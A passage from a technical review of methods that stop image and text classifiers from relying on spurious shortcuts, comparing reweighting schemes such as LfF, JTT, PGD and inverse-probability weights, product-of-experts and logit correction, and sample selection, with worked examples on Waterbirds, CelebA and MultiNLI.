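The whole gain disappears on Colored MNIST, which is unsurprising given the formula for W. An ordinary network learns some of the core feature along with the shortcut, and reached about 50% accuracy on conflicting samples, whereas the network trained with GCE stayed close to random guessing. If the two networks learn similar things, then CE_B ≈ CE_D, every sample gets a weight of about ½, and the second network is effectively training with ERM. LfF therefore depends on its biased network remaining bad at the task.

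The choice of weighting also affects accuracy. RUBi, an earlier method, adjusts the main network's predictions using those of the biased network. When Nam and colleagues replaced W with RUBi's rule, accuracy on Colored MNIST was 52.41%, barely above that of ERM.

Even with GCE, the biased network learns more about the task than it should. Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, compared the GCE network with one trained directly on labels for the spurious attribute. The GCE network did better on unbiased test images, which is undesirable in a network meant to learn the bias, and this narrowed the gap in W between conflicting and aligned samples.

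Their remedy is to remove suspected conflicting samples from the biased network's training data. They briefly train five networks from different random starting points and discard a sample if at least three of them give its label a probability below some threshold. Using five helps because a single network may rely on only part of the spurious attribute. When gender was the shortcut, for example, one network relied mostly on the lips and another on the hair. The discarded samples still get a weight W when the debiased network trains.

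The best amount of amplification also depends on the data. Nam and colleagues used q = 0.7 without tuning it. Liu and colleagues tuned it and chose 0.5 on Waterbirds and CelebA, 0.1 on MultiNLI and 0.00001 on CivilComments. The last value makes GCE practically identical to cross-entropy, so LfF's main component had almost no effect on CivilComments.

### Just Train Twice: a fixed error set

JTT does away with the special loss and the parallel training. It has two stages:

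1. Train a network with ERM for T epochs and collect its error set E, which is every training sample it misclassifies.
2. Train a new network from the start on a dataset that contains each sample in E λ_up times and every other sample once.

The second stage minimises

J(θ) = λ_up · Σ ℓ(x, y; θ) over samples in E + Σ ℓ(x, y; θ) over all other samples.

With λ_up = 1, this is ERM again. Liu and colleagues used T = 60 and λ_up = 100 for Waterbirds, values they chose with the help of group labels on a validation set. (Without such labels, *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) found no improvement over ERM except on MNIST.)

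The network that is meant to know only the shortcut still makes errors for JTT to collect after sixty epochs, because the same tuning led to a strong ℓ₂ penalty, which discourages large parameters. The penalty is 10,000 times as strong as the usual one for this type of network. In the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, ERM with that penalty classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training images correctly, compared with 100% under the standard penalty.

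#### What the error set contains

Liu and colleagues compared the error set with the true group labels, which JTT does not use during training. The worst group, waterbirds on land, is 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set. The error set contained 49 of the group's 56 images, a recall of 87.5%. It had about 257 images in total, which gives a precision of 19.1%.

The other groups' numbers follow from how over-represented each was in the error set. An epoch of the second stage then has 257 × 100 + 4,538 = 30,238 images, divided up like this:

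| Group | Training images | In the error set (approx.) | Share before | Share after upweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 1.2% | 16.2% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 68 | 3.8% | 22.9% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 | 22.0% | 48.0% |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 73.0% | 12.9% |

Upweighting JTT's error set removes most of the bias from the training mixture, even though the set seems poor at identifying bias-conflicting samples. More than half of the set is bias-aligned, and it misses almost two thirds of the landbirds on water. In the original data, 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds have a water background. After upweighting, the figures are 75% and 64%, so the background is only a weak predictor of the type of bird.

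The same calculation works for any dataset. If a group has share r of the data, recall R and precision P, its share after upweighting is

r · (1 + (λ_up − 1)R) / (1 + (λ_up − 1) · rR/P).

As λ_up grows, this approaches P, so no upweighting factor could have raised waterbirds on land above 19.1%. Here are the results for the four datasets that Liu and colleagues used, with their values of λ_up:

| Dataset | Recall of worst group | Precision | λ_up | Worst group's share before | Share after |
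|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 87.5% | 19.1% | 100 | 1.2% | 16.2% |
| CelebA | 94.7% | 9.4% | 50 | 0.9% | 7.8% |
| MultiNLI | 67.1% | 2.2% | 6 | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| CivilComments | 96.9% | 7.8% | 6 | 0.9% | 3.4% |

On MultiNLI, JTT hardly changes the worst group's share, because the error set covers about 30% of the training data and only 2.2% of the examples in that set belong to the worst group.

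In CivilComments, for every identity, toxic comments were about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, and non-toxic ones were less than a tenth as common. The error set is about 11% of the training data, which is also the share of toxic comments. The first network therefore appears to have answered "non-toxic" nearly every time. If so, its errors are mostly examples of the rare label and have little to do with the shortcut, and JTT mostly rebalances the two labels. Liu and colleagues note that simple label balancing does about as well as group DRO on this dataset.

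The same pattern is milder in CelebA, where blond women make up about three quarters of the error set. They are bias-aligned but have the rarer label.

#### Which parts of the error set matter?

Liu and colleagues changed the Waterbirds error set in several ways and retrained. Worst-group accuracy was 86.7% with the original set and 86.0% when they replaced every image with a random one from the same group. The particular images therefore barely matter, as long as the number of images from each group stays the same. This makes it less likely that JTT works by finding unusually instructive images.

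Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%, although these images agree with the shortcut. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to label imbalance, since waterbirds are only 23% of the training set and extra copies of any waterbird help. Another possible reason is that the network could learn the original shortcut in reverse. If λ_up stayed at 100, the second-stage training set would contain 6,916 landbirds on water and only 1,057 waterbirds on water, so a water background would indicate a landbird 87% of the time.

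The same problem arises even when the bias-conflicting images are identified perfectly. Liu and colleagues used the true group labels to upweight exactly those images, and worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, where JTT reached 81.1%. Waterbirds has 62 landbirds for every waterbird on land backgrounds, but fewer than six waterbirds for every landbird on water. Upweighting by 62 balances the land images but leaves 11 landbirds for every waterbird on water, while upweighting by six balances the water images but leaves about ten landbirds for every waterbird on land. No single factor can balance both, so an error set that perfectly identified the conflicting samples would not be the best one for JTT.

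Images in the error set can be replaced at random only if the replacements have the same labels. When Liu and colleagues replaced the aligned images in the error set with random aligned images, worst-group accuracy fell clearly. Landbirds on land make up 77% of aligned images, whereas almost all the aligned images in the original error set were waterbirds. Replacing the conflicting images with random conflicting ones lowered worst-group accuracy much less.

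### Why not keep the error set up to date?

JTT's second network soon stops making the first network's mistakes, which is a possible reason to refresh the error set during training. Liu and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds. They trained the first network for 50 epochs as usual, then replaced the error set every K epochs with the second network's current errors. They retuned all the settings for each K.

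| Epochs between updates (K) | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 88.6% | 93.1% |
| 30 | 86.8% | 91.4% |
| 20 | 72.1% | 86.3% |
| 10 | 77.1% | 89.2% |

Frequent updates lowered the score by more than ten points, although the trend is not perfectly regular, since K = 20 did worse than K = 10. Updating every 50 epochs did not lower the score below the 86.7% of standard JTT.

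Liu and colleagues don't give a reason. A plausible one is that upweighting removes the errors it relies on. Once the second network classifies the waterbirds on land correctly, they drop out of the error set and return to their original weight of one. The background becomes a good predictor again, the network gradually returns to relying on it, and the same images are misclassified at the next update. A fixed set avoids this cycle because the network that produced it never trains on the new weights. LfF also avoids it, even though it changes its weights at every step, because its biased network trains on unweighted batches. Only the CE_D term in W changes with the debiased network.

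CVaR DRO has no such protection, since it takes its weights from the same network it is training. Liu and colleagues tracked which examples it selected during training. On Waterbirds, the selected fifth of the data sometimes contained as little as 20% of the waterbirds on land, no more than a random fifth would. JTT's fixed set contained nearly 90% of them. On CelebA, blond men made up a slightly larger share of the selected images than of JTT's error set, but CVaR DRO selected so few images that they covered only 13% of the group, compared with nearly 95% for JTT. On MultiNLI, the worst group's share of the selected samples fell steadily during training.

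This comparison alone does not prove that the changing set is the cause, because JTT keeps every other sample at its normal weight, while CVaR DRO with α = 0.2 ignores 80% of the data at each step. The test with different values of K is better evidence, since it changes only how often JTT updates its error set. However, it covers only one dataset, where the first network's errors happened to produce a nearly unbiased mixture.

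## What other signals and corrections have been tried?

LfF and JTT both weight a training sample according to how well a biased model predicts its label. Later methods use other signals from the biased model to identify samples that conflict with the bias, or calculate the weight differently. Some leave the sample weights unchanged and correct the main network's output during training.

### The size of the gradient

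Ahn, Kim and Yun (2022), in *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-Sample Gradient*, propose a method called PGD. They train a biased network with GCE, then compute the gradient of each sample's cross-entropy loss with respect to the parameters of the last layer. After that they continue training the same network, on batches that include sample i with probability

h(i) = ‖∇ℓᵢ‖ / Σⱼ ‖∇ℓⱼ‖.

Ahn and colleagues argue that a gradient carries more information than a loss, because it has one entry for every pairing of a feature and a class. PGD uses only its length, though, and for two classes this has a simple form. If z is the list of features that reaches the last layer and p is the probability of the correct label, then (leaving out the layer's constant terms)

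‖∇ℓ‖ = √2 · (1 − p) · ‖z‖.

With more classes, the factor √2 becomes a number between 1 and √2. The main information added beyond the loss is therefore ‖z‖, the overall strength of the features.

The theoretical argument for PGD uses Fisher information, which measures how precisely a dataset determines a model's parameters. Ahn and colleagues bound the expected test loss by a product of two terms, only one of which depends on how often each training sample is drawn. They show that sampling by gradient norm minimises this term in a toy problem with a single parameter θ, where majority samples have the loss ½(θ + a)² and minority samples ½(θ − a)². With 95 majority and 5 minority samples, ordinary training settles at θ = −0.9a, where the gradient has size 0.1a for majority samples and 1.9a for minority samples. PGD therefore draws each minority sample 19 times as often as each majority sample,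 and the two groups get equal shares of the batches. The shares are equal for any group sizes because the two groups' gradients must cancel where the average loss is lowest, but this isn't guaranteed for a network trained with GCE.

On Colored MNIST with 0.5% conflicting samples, PGD reached 96.88% accuracy, compared with 60.94% for ERM, 91.35% for LfF and 85.84% for JTT. Ahn and colleagues also built a harder set with seven spurious attributes, each of which disagreed with the digit in 10% of images. PGD scored 61.38% on this set, while ERM, LfF and JTT scored between 19% and 26%. The CelebA result is less reliable because the reported worst-group accuracy of 88.8% is higher than the reported average of 88.6%, which is impossible if both come from the same test.

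### Unusual features

A biased network can also classify a conflicting sample correctly and still represent it oddly. Pastore, Ciranni and colleagues (2024), in *Looking at Model Debiasing through the Lens of Anomaly Detection*, look for such samples with a method called MoDAD. They train a network with GCE and fit a one-class support vector machine to the features of each class. This is an older technique that draws a boundary around the bulk of a set of points. It gives a sample with features z the score

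s(z) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(z, zᵢ) − λ,

where K measures similarity to the training points zᵢ, and αᵢ and λ are learned. MoDAD treats samples below a threshold, set separately for each class, as bias-conflicting. It then fine-tunes an ERM network on batches in which these samples, with augmented copies, outnumber the others four to one.

On Waterbirds this detector had an F1 score of 0.70, compared with 0.42 for JTT's error set. (F1 combines precision and recall, and is 1 for perfect detection.) To test whether better detection led to better classifiers, Pastore and colleagues replaced their detector with JTT's error set and left the rest of their pipeline unchanged. Accuracy on conflicting test images fell from 89.43% to 87.93% on Waterbirds, and from 68.33% to 61.13% on BFFHQ, a set of face photographs with age as the label, gender as the spurious attribute and only 0.5% conflicting samples. A single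 detector for all classes did even worse on both datasets.

Detection can still improve. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 0.5% conflicting samples, the same pipeline scored 27.26% using MoDAD's guesses about which samples conflict and 35.98% using the correct answers. Perfect identification made JTT worse on Waterbirds, but the labels there are imbalanced, while the ten classes of Corrupted CIFAR-10 are equally common.

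An outlier may also be a labelling mistake. Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, therefore do the opposite of MoDAD and remove outliers from JTT's error set before upweighting it. They measure how far a sample's features x lie from the average μ of its class, allowing for the usual spread Σ of the features:

M(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

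Worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI rose from 75.5% to 77.3%. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, it stayed at about 50%. Chen and colleagues checked 100 outliers and 100 other training examples from each dataset by hand. On FEVER, they found 24 labelling errors among the outliers and 1 among the other examples. On MultiNLI, they found 10 among the outliers and 4 among the others. Most outliers were therefore correctly labelled, but hardly any came from MultiNLI's worst group, so removing them did that group little harm.

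Fazla and Hashemi's 2026 selection method uses a sample's cumulative loss over training instead of its loss at one point.

### Inverse probabilities

*Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) derives sample weights directly from the correlation between the core feature u and the spurious attribute b. Each combination of u and b appears in the training data with probability p(b)·p(u | b), and the bias comes from p(u | b). Multiplying each sample's loss by 1/p(u | b) cancels that factor.

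In Waterbirds, for example, 85.2% of the 1,241 training images with water backgrounds show waterbirds and 14.8% show landbirds, so the weights are 1.17 and 6.74. Each kind of bird then has a total weight of 1,241 on water, and a water background no longer predicts the label. On land the weights are 63.5 for waterbirds and 1.02 for landbirds, and JTT cannot make this correction because it uses a single factor.

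Since b is unknown, Do and colleagues train a biased network with GCE and use its probability for the given label in place of p(u | b):

w = min(1/p_B(y | x), γ).

The cap γ prevents extremely large weights. It also affects the weights more than the derivation suggests, because GCE does not give accurate probabilities. If a network could see only the background and minimised GCE completely, its probability for each label would be proportional to the true probability raised to the power 1/(1 − q), or about 3.3 for q = 0.7. It would give landbirds on water a probability of 0.3% instead of 14.8%. Their weight would be 340 instead of 6.74, and the weight of waterbirds on land would be close to a million. With a cap of a few hundred or less, nearly all conflicting samples end up with the same weight, much as in JTT.

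Do and colleagues tried caps (γ) from 50 to a million on Colored MNIST with 0.5% conflicting samples. Accuracy on conflicting test images was highest at γ = 200. They attribute this to the ratio of aligned to conflicting samples, 0.995/0.005 ≈ 200. That ratio gives the two kinds of sample equal total weight. The formula 1/p(u | b) requires a ratio of about 1,800 if the conflicting images of each colour are spread evenly over nine digits. The best setting therefore corrected only part of the correlation.

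When the true spurious attribute was known, weighting the loss worked better than drawing samples in proportion to w, although the two are equivalent on average. Drawing samples this way can repeat a few of them many times, which makes the training data less varied. The weights start equal and move gradually to their final values, since otherwise the network learns very slowly from the aligned majority.

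### Focal loss

Lin and colleagues introduced the focal loss in 2017 to make a network concentrate on hard examples:

FL = (1 − p)^q · (−ln p).

Here p comes from the network being trained, so the method, like CVaR DRO, needs no second model. It probably also shares CVaR DRO's drawback that a conflicting sample loses its extra weight as soon as the network fits it.

*Signal Is Harder To Learn Than Bias* (Vandenhirtz, Manduchi and colleagues, 2023) keeps the formula but takes p in the first factor from a separate biased network, which gives the weight (1 − p_B)^q. The table compares this and other weights for the two Colored MNIST images used earlier, a red zero with p_B = 95% and a red seven with p_B = 0.56%. The last column assumes 99 aligned images for every conflicting one.

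| Weight | Red zero (aligned) | Red seven (conflicting) | Ratio | Conflicting images' share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfF | 0.05 | 0.85 | 16 | 14% |
| 1 − p_B | 0.05 | 0.99 | 20 | 17% |
| JTT with λ_up = 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1/p_B without a cap | 1.05 | 180 | 171 | 63% |

PGD's sampling probabilities for the two images differ by a factor of about 26 if their features are equally strong. This is somewhat more than the factor for 1 − p_B, because the gradient is longer when the network puts nearly all the remaining probability on a single wrong digit, as it does for the red seven. None of these weights gives conflicting images the 90% share they have in an unbiased set of ten digits and ten colours.

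Vandenhirtz and colleagues compared their weight with LfF's inside the same network, which also contains an autoencoder for visualising the bias. Their weight did better in 11 of 12 settings, for example by 80.03% to 74.22% on Colored MNIST with 1% conflicting samples. However, the complete LfF method beat their complete method on Corrupted CIFAR-10 at 1%, by 39.39% to 35.17%, so the choice of weight mattered less there than the rest of the design. On Colored MNIST with 10% or 20% conflicting samples, ERM beat every debiasing method they tried.

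### Product of experts

All the methods so far change how much a sample counts. A product of experts instead combines the predictions of the two models during training. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, train a biased model first, freeze it, and then train the main model on the combined prediction

p̂ = softmax(ln p + ln b),

where p and b are the probabilities that the main and the biased model give to the labels. The softmax function rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to 1. At test time they use the main model alone.

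The justification is Bayes' rule. If the spurious attribute and the rest of the input are independent once the label is known, the correct probability for each label is proportional to the probability given the rest of the input, times the probability given the attribute, divided by the label's overall frequency. The biased model supplies the second factor, which leaves the first to the main model. (Clark and colleagues leave out the division, since the labels in their data are balanced or they want to remove label frequencies anyway.)

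#### A two-class example

With two labels, let m and w be the log-odds that the main and the biased model give to the correct label. Log-odds of 0 mean an even guess, and 2.94 means 95%. The combined log-odds are m + w, so the loss is

ℓ = ln(1 + e^(−(m+w))),

and the correction to the main model's output is 1 − σ(m + w), where σ turns log-odds back into a probability. The table gives this correction at three stages of training.

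| Biased model's probability for the correct label | Main model at 50% | Main model at 80% | Main model at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (right) | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| 50% (unsure) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 5% (wrong) | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

The middle row is the same as ordinary cross-entropy. When the biased model is already right, an untrained main model receives a tenth of the usual correction, and soon almost none. When the biased model is wrong, the correction stays large even after the main model assigns the correct label a probability of 95%. At that point, a weight of 1 − b would leave only a small correction, 0.95 times the ordinary 0.05.

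The method also stops training from pushing the main model to use the background. Say the biased model gives every water picture in Waterbirds the true frequencies, 85.2% waterbird and 14.8% landbird, and the main model still gives both classes equal probability. Each of the 1,057 waterbirds then pushes the main model's output towards "waterbird" by 0.148, and each of the 184 landbirds pushes it towards "landbird" by 0.852. The total is about 157 in each direction, so the pushes cancel.

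#### Does it beat weighting?

Clark and colleagues compared the product against a weight of 1 − b on several tasks where the shortcut fails at test time. They knew each shortcut in advance and built the biased model by hand. The scores are percentages, mostly accuracy.

| Test | Shortcut | Ordinary training | Weight 1 − b | Product | Learned product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI with a helpful token | Token names the label 80% of the time | 69.36 | 75.44 | 76.27 | 76.77 |
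| MultiNLI with an excluding token | Token names a wrong label 97% of the time | 68.06 | 70.36 | 77.33 | 77.90 |
| VQA-CP, questions about images | Usual answer for the type of question | 39.18 | 40.06 | 39.93 | 52.05 |
| HANS, sentence pairs | Shared words suggest that one sentence follows from the other | 62.40 | 69.19 | 67.92 | 66.15 |
| Adversarial SQuAD, reading comprehension | Answer is in the sentence most like the question | 42.54 | 41.55 | 47.17 | 51.84 |

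The second row shows the limitation of weighting most clearly. The token rules out one of three labels, so the biased model gives the correct label a probability of about 50% on almost every example, and the weights are nearly equal. The product uses the probabilities of all three labels, including the one the token rules out.

The product fails when its independence assumption is false. In another synthetic test, part of the input revealed when the token was unreliable. The main model learned to subtract the biased model's prediction in those cases, and at test time it gave the label named by the token only 22.5%, whereas a neutral model would have given it a third. The learned product in the last column addresses this by multiplying ln b by a learned number g(x) ≥ 0, which sets how much to trust the biased model on that input. A penalty prevents the network from setting g to zero everywhere.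 Clark and colleagues chose the penalty's strength using the test sets, so the results in that column are optimistic.

Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) showed in *Learning from others' mistakes* that the biased model does not have to be built by hand. They trained a language model with 4 million parameters on the same data as a main model with 110 million, and the small model learned two known shortcuts by itself. Among 1,000 of its most confident errors on MultiNLI, 46% were predictions of "contradiction", nearly all for sentences with a negation word. Another 51% were predictions that the second sentence followed from the first, mostly for pairs with many words in common.

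The product raised accuracy from 26.74% to 56.41% on the half of HANS where shared words are misleading, but lowered it from 98.12% to 81.13% on the half where they point to the right answer. Accuracy over the whole test rose by about six points. On ordinary MultiNLI data, it fell from 84.52% to 81.35%. Sanh and colleagues recovered most of that drop by adding the usual cross-entropy to the objective, but this removed about half the gain on the misleading pairs.

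#### A 2026 study with a different formula

Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, applies the idea to SNLI, a set of 570,000 sentence pairs similar to MultiNLI. The biased model sees only the second sentence, called the hypothesis. Despite the title, the method is not a product of experts. It multiplies each sample's loss by

w = 1 / (c^1.5 + ε),

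where c is the biased model's highest probability for any label and ε is a small constant, and then divides by the average weight. The biased model's predictions never enter the main model's output, so this is inverse-confidence weighting.

Mathew's formula also differs from the inverse-probability weight of Do and colleagues, which uses the probability of the correct label. If the biased model assigns 91% probability to a wrong label, the correct label gets at most 9%, so Do and colleagues' formula gives the sample a weight of at least 11. Mathew's formula gives it 1.15 before averaging, close to the minimum of 1, even though such a sample contradicts the shortcut.

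Accuracy was 89.10%, compared with 89.30% for standard training, and agreement with the biased model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%. The drop in agreement is hard to interpret because a perfect classifier would agree with the biased model exactly as often as the biased model is right, and Mathew gives that accuracy as both 57.7% and 45.80%. If 57.7% is correct, both trained models agreed with the biased model less often than a perfect classifier would. The example weights in the paper also don't match the formula. They differ by a factor of 10 between confidences of 38% and 91%, but the formula gives a factor of 3.7. The plot supporting the exponent of 1.5 is labelled as simulated. The study is therefore weak evidence for inverse-confidence weighting, and it does not test the product.

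### Logit correction

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction*, also change the main network's output during training. They add the logarithm of a group's estimated share of the data to each logit, the raw score that the network gives a label:

corrected score for label y = f_y(x) + ln P̂(y, a).

Here a is the sample's spurious attribute, and P̂(y, a) is the share of training samples with that attribute and label y. The network trains with cross-entropy on the corrected scores and uses f alone at test time.

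For a picture with a water background in Waterbirds, the correction favours "waterbird" over "landbird" by ln(1,057/184) = 1.75. If the bird is a landbird, the network must overcome this lead before the loss gets small. For a waterbird on land, the lead is ln(3,498/56) = 4.13, so the network must classify the rarest group with the largest margin.

If the groups are known exactly, logit correction is equivalent to a product of experts whose biased model gives the true label frequencies for each background, because the two scores differ only by ln P(a), which is the same for all labels and cancels in the softmax. The methods differ in how they estimate these frequencies. Logit correction treats the biased network's prediction as a guess about the attribute (a picture it calls "waterbird" probably has a water background) and counts the labels that go with each guess. Overconfidence in the biased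 network therefore does no harm, as long as the network recognises the attribute.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues prove that the ideal solution under this loss maximises the average of the group accuracies if each sample has one definite attribute value. The basic version also assumes that each label is paired with one attribute value. On BFFHQ, replacing LfF's weights with the correction in the same pipeline raised accuracy on conflicting images from 62.2% to 66.51%. Blending each suspected conflicting image with an aligned one of the same label raised it further to 69.67%.

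### Turning errors into groups

Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL; Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) uses a biased model to create substitutes for missing group labels. It divides the training data into two sets, called environments, which then serve as the groups in a method that requires them, such as group DRO.

To find the division, EIIL keeps an ordinary ERM model fixed and multiplies its output by a number s, initially 1. It gives sample i a probability qᵢ(e) of belonging to environment e, and adjusts these probabilities to make the following as large as possible:

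‖∂/∂s (1/N) Σᵢ qᵢ(e) · ℓ(s·f(xᵢ), yᵢ)‖ at s = 1.

This penalty is large when an environment's loss would improve a lot if the model became more or less confident. Suppose a two-class model follows the background with 95% confidence. A sample whose background matches its label contributes −0.15 to the derivative, and one whose background conflicts with its label contributes +2.80. These contributions offset each other when the samples share an environment, so the penalty is largest when they are separated. Creager and colleagues prove that if the reference model uses only the spurious attribute, the best division puts samples that agree with that attribute in one environment and all others in the second.

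On Waterbirds, EIIL followed by group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for group DRO with true group labels. A reference model that had not finished training worked better than a fully trained one. CivilComments was too large for the full procedure, so EIIL was run with a faster approximation that separated the reference model's errors from its correct answers. Worst-group accuracy rose from 61.6% to 67.0%, compared with 69.8% with true labels. These errors are essentially JTT's error set, but group DRO adjusts the weight between the two sets during training. EIIL fails when the reference model already relies on the core feature.

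### Retraining only the last layer

An ERM network may have learned to recognise the bird but still give the background too much weight in its last layer. In that case, engineers can keep the learned features and retrain only that layer, which takes much less compute than training a second network.

Selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), which LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar proposed in 2023, finetunes a model's last layer on held-out samples that the model misclassifies, or on which two versions of the model disagree. One version may be an earlier checkpoint from the same training run. Measuring disagreement doesn't require the correct answers, so engineers need labels only for the samples they select. LaBonte and colleagues report that on four benchmarks, SELF nearly matched the performance of retraining the last layer on group-balanced data, with labels for less than 3% of the held-out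 data.

Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR), also from 2023, uses all the held-out samples and weights each one by

μ ∝ β_y · e^(−γp),

where p is the ERM model's probability for the correct label, γ sets the strength and β_y compensates for unequal label frequencies. The largest possible ratio between two samples with the same label is e^γ, so no separate cap is necessary. Using held-out data also avoids the problem of memorised training samples.

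### Which differences matter?

Do and colleagues ran several of these methods with the same networks, data augmentation and optimisers. The table gives accuracy for some of their settings. BAR is a set of action photographs in which each action usually happens in one kind of place. The CelebA versions are subsets chosen to have a stronger correlation than the original.

| Dataset | Conflicting share | ERM | LfF | PGD | Inverse probability |
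|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 80.18 | 93.38 | 96.15 | 95.57 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 1% | 34.56 | 53.36 | 47.38 | 51.64 |
| Biased CelebA | 0.5% | 77.43 | 77.81 | 78.07 | 87.54 |
| Biased CelebA | 5% | 86.35 | 80.22 | 83.47 | 87.43 |
| BAR | unknown | 68.45 | 62.09 | 70.49 | 71.24 |

The ranking of the methods changes from one dataset to the next, and both LfF and PGD perform worse than ERM in some cases. Inverse-probability weighting never does, but it is the paper's own method, and the other methods mostly kept their default settings apart from the learning rate.

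Training choices largely unrelated to the weighting formula can matter as much as the formula. PGD without GCE or data augmentation scored 84.93% on Colored MNIST with 0.5% conflicting samples. Adding only GCE raised this to 93.18%, adding only augmentation raised it to 91.19%, and adding both raised it to 96.88%. The augmentation included random colour changes, which could directly weaken a colour shortcut. Do and colleagues left these changes out for that reason, and PGD still did well on their version of the dataset.

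The most consistent gains come from keeping the biased model biased and from identifying conflicting samples more accurately, especially when there are very few of them. The exact function that turns p into a weight matters less, as long as it gives conflicting samples enough total weight. Correcting the output clearly works better than weighting when the shortcut rules out some labels but doesn't identify the right one. In other cases the evidence is mixed. Logit correction beat LfF's weights by about four points on BFFHQ, but simple weighting beat the product of experts on HANS.

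## Can the shortcut be avoided by choosing which samples to train on?

Sample selection discards part of the data and trains an ordinary network on the rest, which is equivalent to reweighting every sample by one or zero. The choice is simple when group labels are available. The smallest group in Waterbirds, waterbirds on land, has 56 images, so drawing 56 from each group gives a set of 224 images, under 5% of the data, in which background and bird are uncorrelated. Without group labels, engineers need a score for each sample, and researchers disagree about whether to keep or discard the samples that score high.

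### Scoring samples by difficulty

Most of the scores come from work on data pruning, which tries to shrink a training set without lowering average accuracy. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, introduced the EL2N score, short for "error L2-norm". It is the distance between a network's prediction and the correct label a few epochs into training:

EL2N(x, y) = E ‖p(x) − y‖.

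Here p(x) is the list of probabilities for all labels, y is a list with 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, and E is an average over training runs with different random starting points (ten in the experiments). With two labels, this score is PGD's gradient length without the factor for feature strength. A prediction that gives the correct label 95% probability scores 0.07, and one that gives it 5% scores 1.34.

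Paul and colleagues prove that leaving a sample out of a training step changes how fast the loss on any other sample falls by at most a constant times the length of the omitted sample's gradient. EL2N approximates that length, so samples with low scores are safe to remove. A high score doesn't prove that a sample must be kept, since large gradients can cancel out. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, the team removed the lower-scoring half without losing accuracy. Accuracy dropped sharply when they kept only a very small share of the samples, and in that case leaving out the very highest scorers as well helped.

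The forgetting score covers the whole training run. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) count how often a sample goes from correctly classified to misclassified between one appearance in a batch and the next. Samples that the network never classifies correctly rank above all others. About 31% of CIFAR-10 images were not forgotten in any of five runs. These tend to be obvious cases, such as a plane in a clear sky, while the most forgotten images have unusual features or wrong labels.

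Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, used forgetting to look for bias-conflicting samples. They trained a simple model that only averages the words of each sentence and collected every MultiNLI pair it forgot or never learned, about 16% of the training set. In the full set, 31.5% of contradictions contain a negation word or similar cue, compared with 10.4% of the other pairs. In the forgettable set, the figures are 9.9% and 11.5%, so the correlation disappears.

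They then trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on all the data and afterwards on the forgettable pairs alone. The extra training raised accuracy on HANS from 62.9% to 70.5% but lowered accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs from 84.4% to 83.1%. Extra training on the same number of random pairs gave only 63.6% on HANS, so most of the gain came from the choice of pairs. However, BERT did poorly when they trained it on only the forgettable pairs from the start, even though those pairs contain little bias.

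### Keeping the hardest samples

Dharmasiri and colleagues tested this on a larger scale, using ten datasets, five scores and five selection policies. Three of the scores, EL2N, forgetting and uncertainty (how evenly the network spreads its probability over the labels), depend on how a network learns the task. The other two use only features from a pretrained network. One measures a sample's distance from the centre of its class, and the other measures its distance from the nearest cluster of similar samples. The policies keep the samples with the highest scores, the lowest scores, scores near the median, a mixture from all levels, or a random subset. All five draw equally from each class as far as possible.

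The learning-based scores detect bias-conflicting samples. Dharmasiri and colleagues measure this by average precision, which is high if a ranking puts the conflicting samples first and about equal to their share of the data if the ranking is random. EL2N and uncertainty did substantially better than random on all five datasets in the main comparison. Forgetting was less consistent. It scored 23.9% on Waterbirds, against 4.7% for a random ranking, but only 35.9% against 30.4% on MetaShift, a set of cats and dogs photographed indoors or outdoors. Distance from the class centre was almost uninformative on the more realistic datasets, such as CivilComments, where it scored 37.3% and a random ranking scored 38.2%.

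The choice of policy therefore matters more with a learning-based score. UrbanCars is a dataset of city and country cars. In the UrbanCars-C version, the spurious attribute is an object next to the car. With two equally common labels, the bias level from the first section runs from 1 (no correlation) to 2 (perfect correlation). The bias level was 1.92 in a random tenth of UrbanCars-C, 1.54 in the hardest tenth by EL2N, and 2.0 in the easiest tenth.

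Training on a less biased subset did not reliably make the network more robust. The table gives worst-group accuracy after training on 10% or 40% of the data. "Hardest" means the samples with the highest EL2N scores, and "balanced" means a random subset chosen using the true group labels so that the groups are as equal in size as possible. The spurious attribute in UrbanCars-B is the background.

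| Dataset | Random 10% | Hardest 10% | Balanced 10% | Random 40% | Hardest 40% | Balanced 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 40.5 | 68.5 | 88.6 | 58.2 | 74.6 | 83.3 |
| Colored MNIST | 24.8 | 87.9 | 95.0 | 62.0 | 87.2 | 84.4 |
| UrbanCars-B | 32.4 | 44.4 | 76.4 | 44.8 | 52.0 | 64.0 |
| MetaShift | 58.5 | 11.4 | 81.7 | 73.8 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
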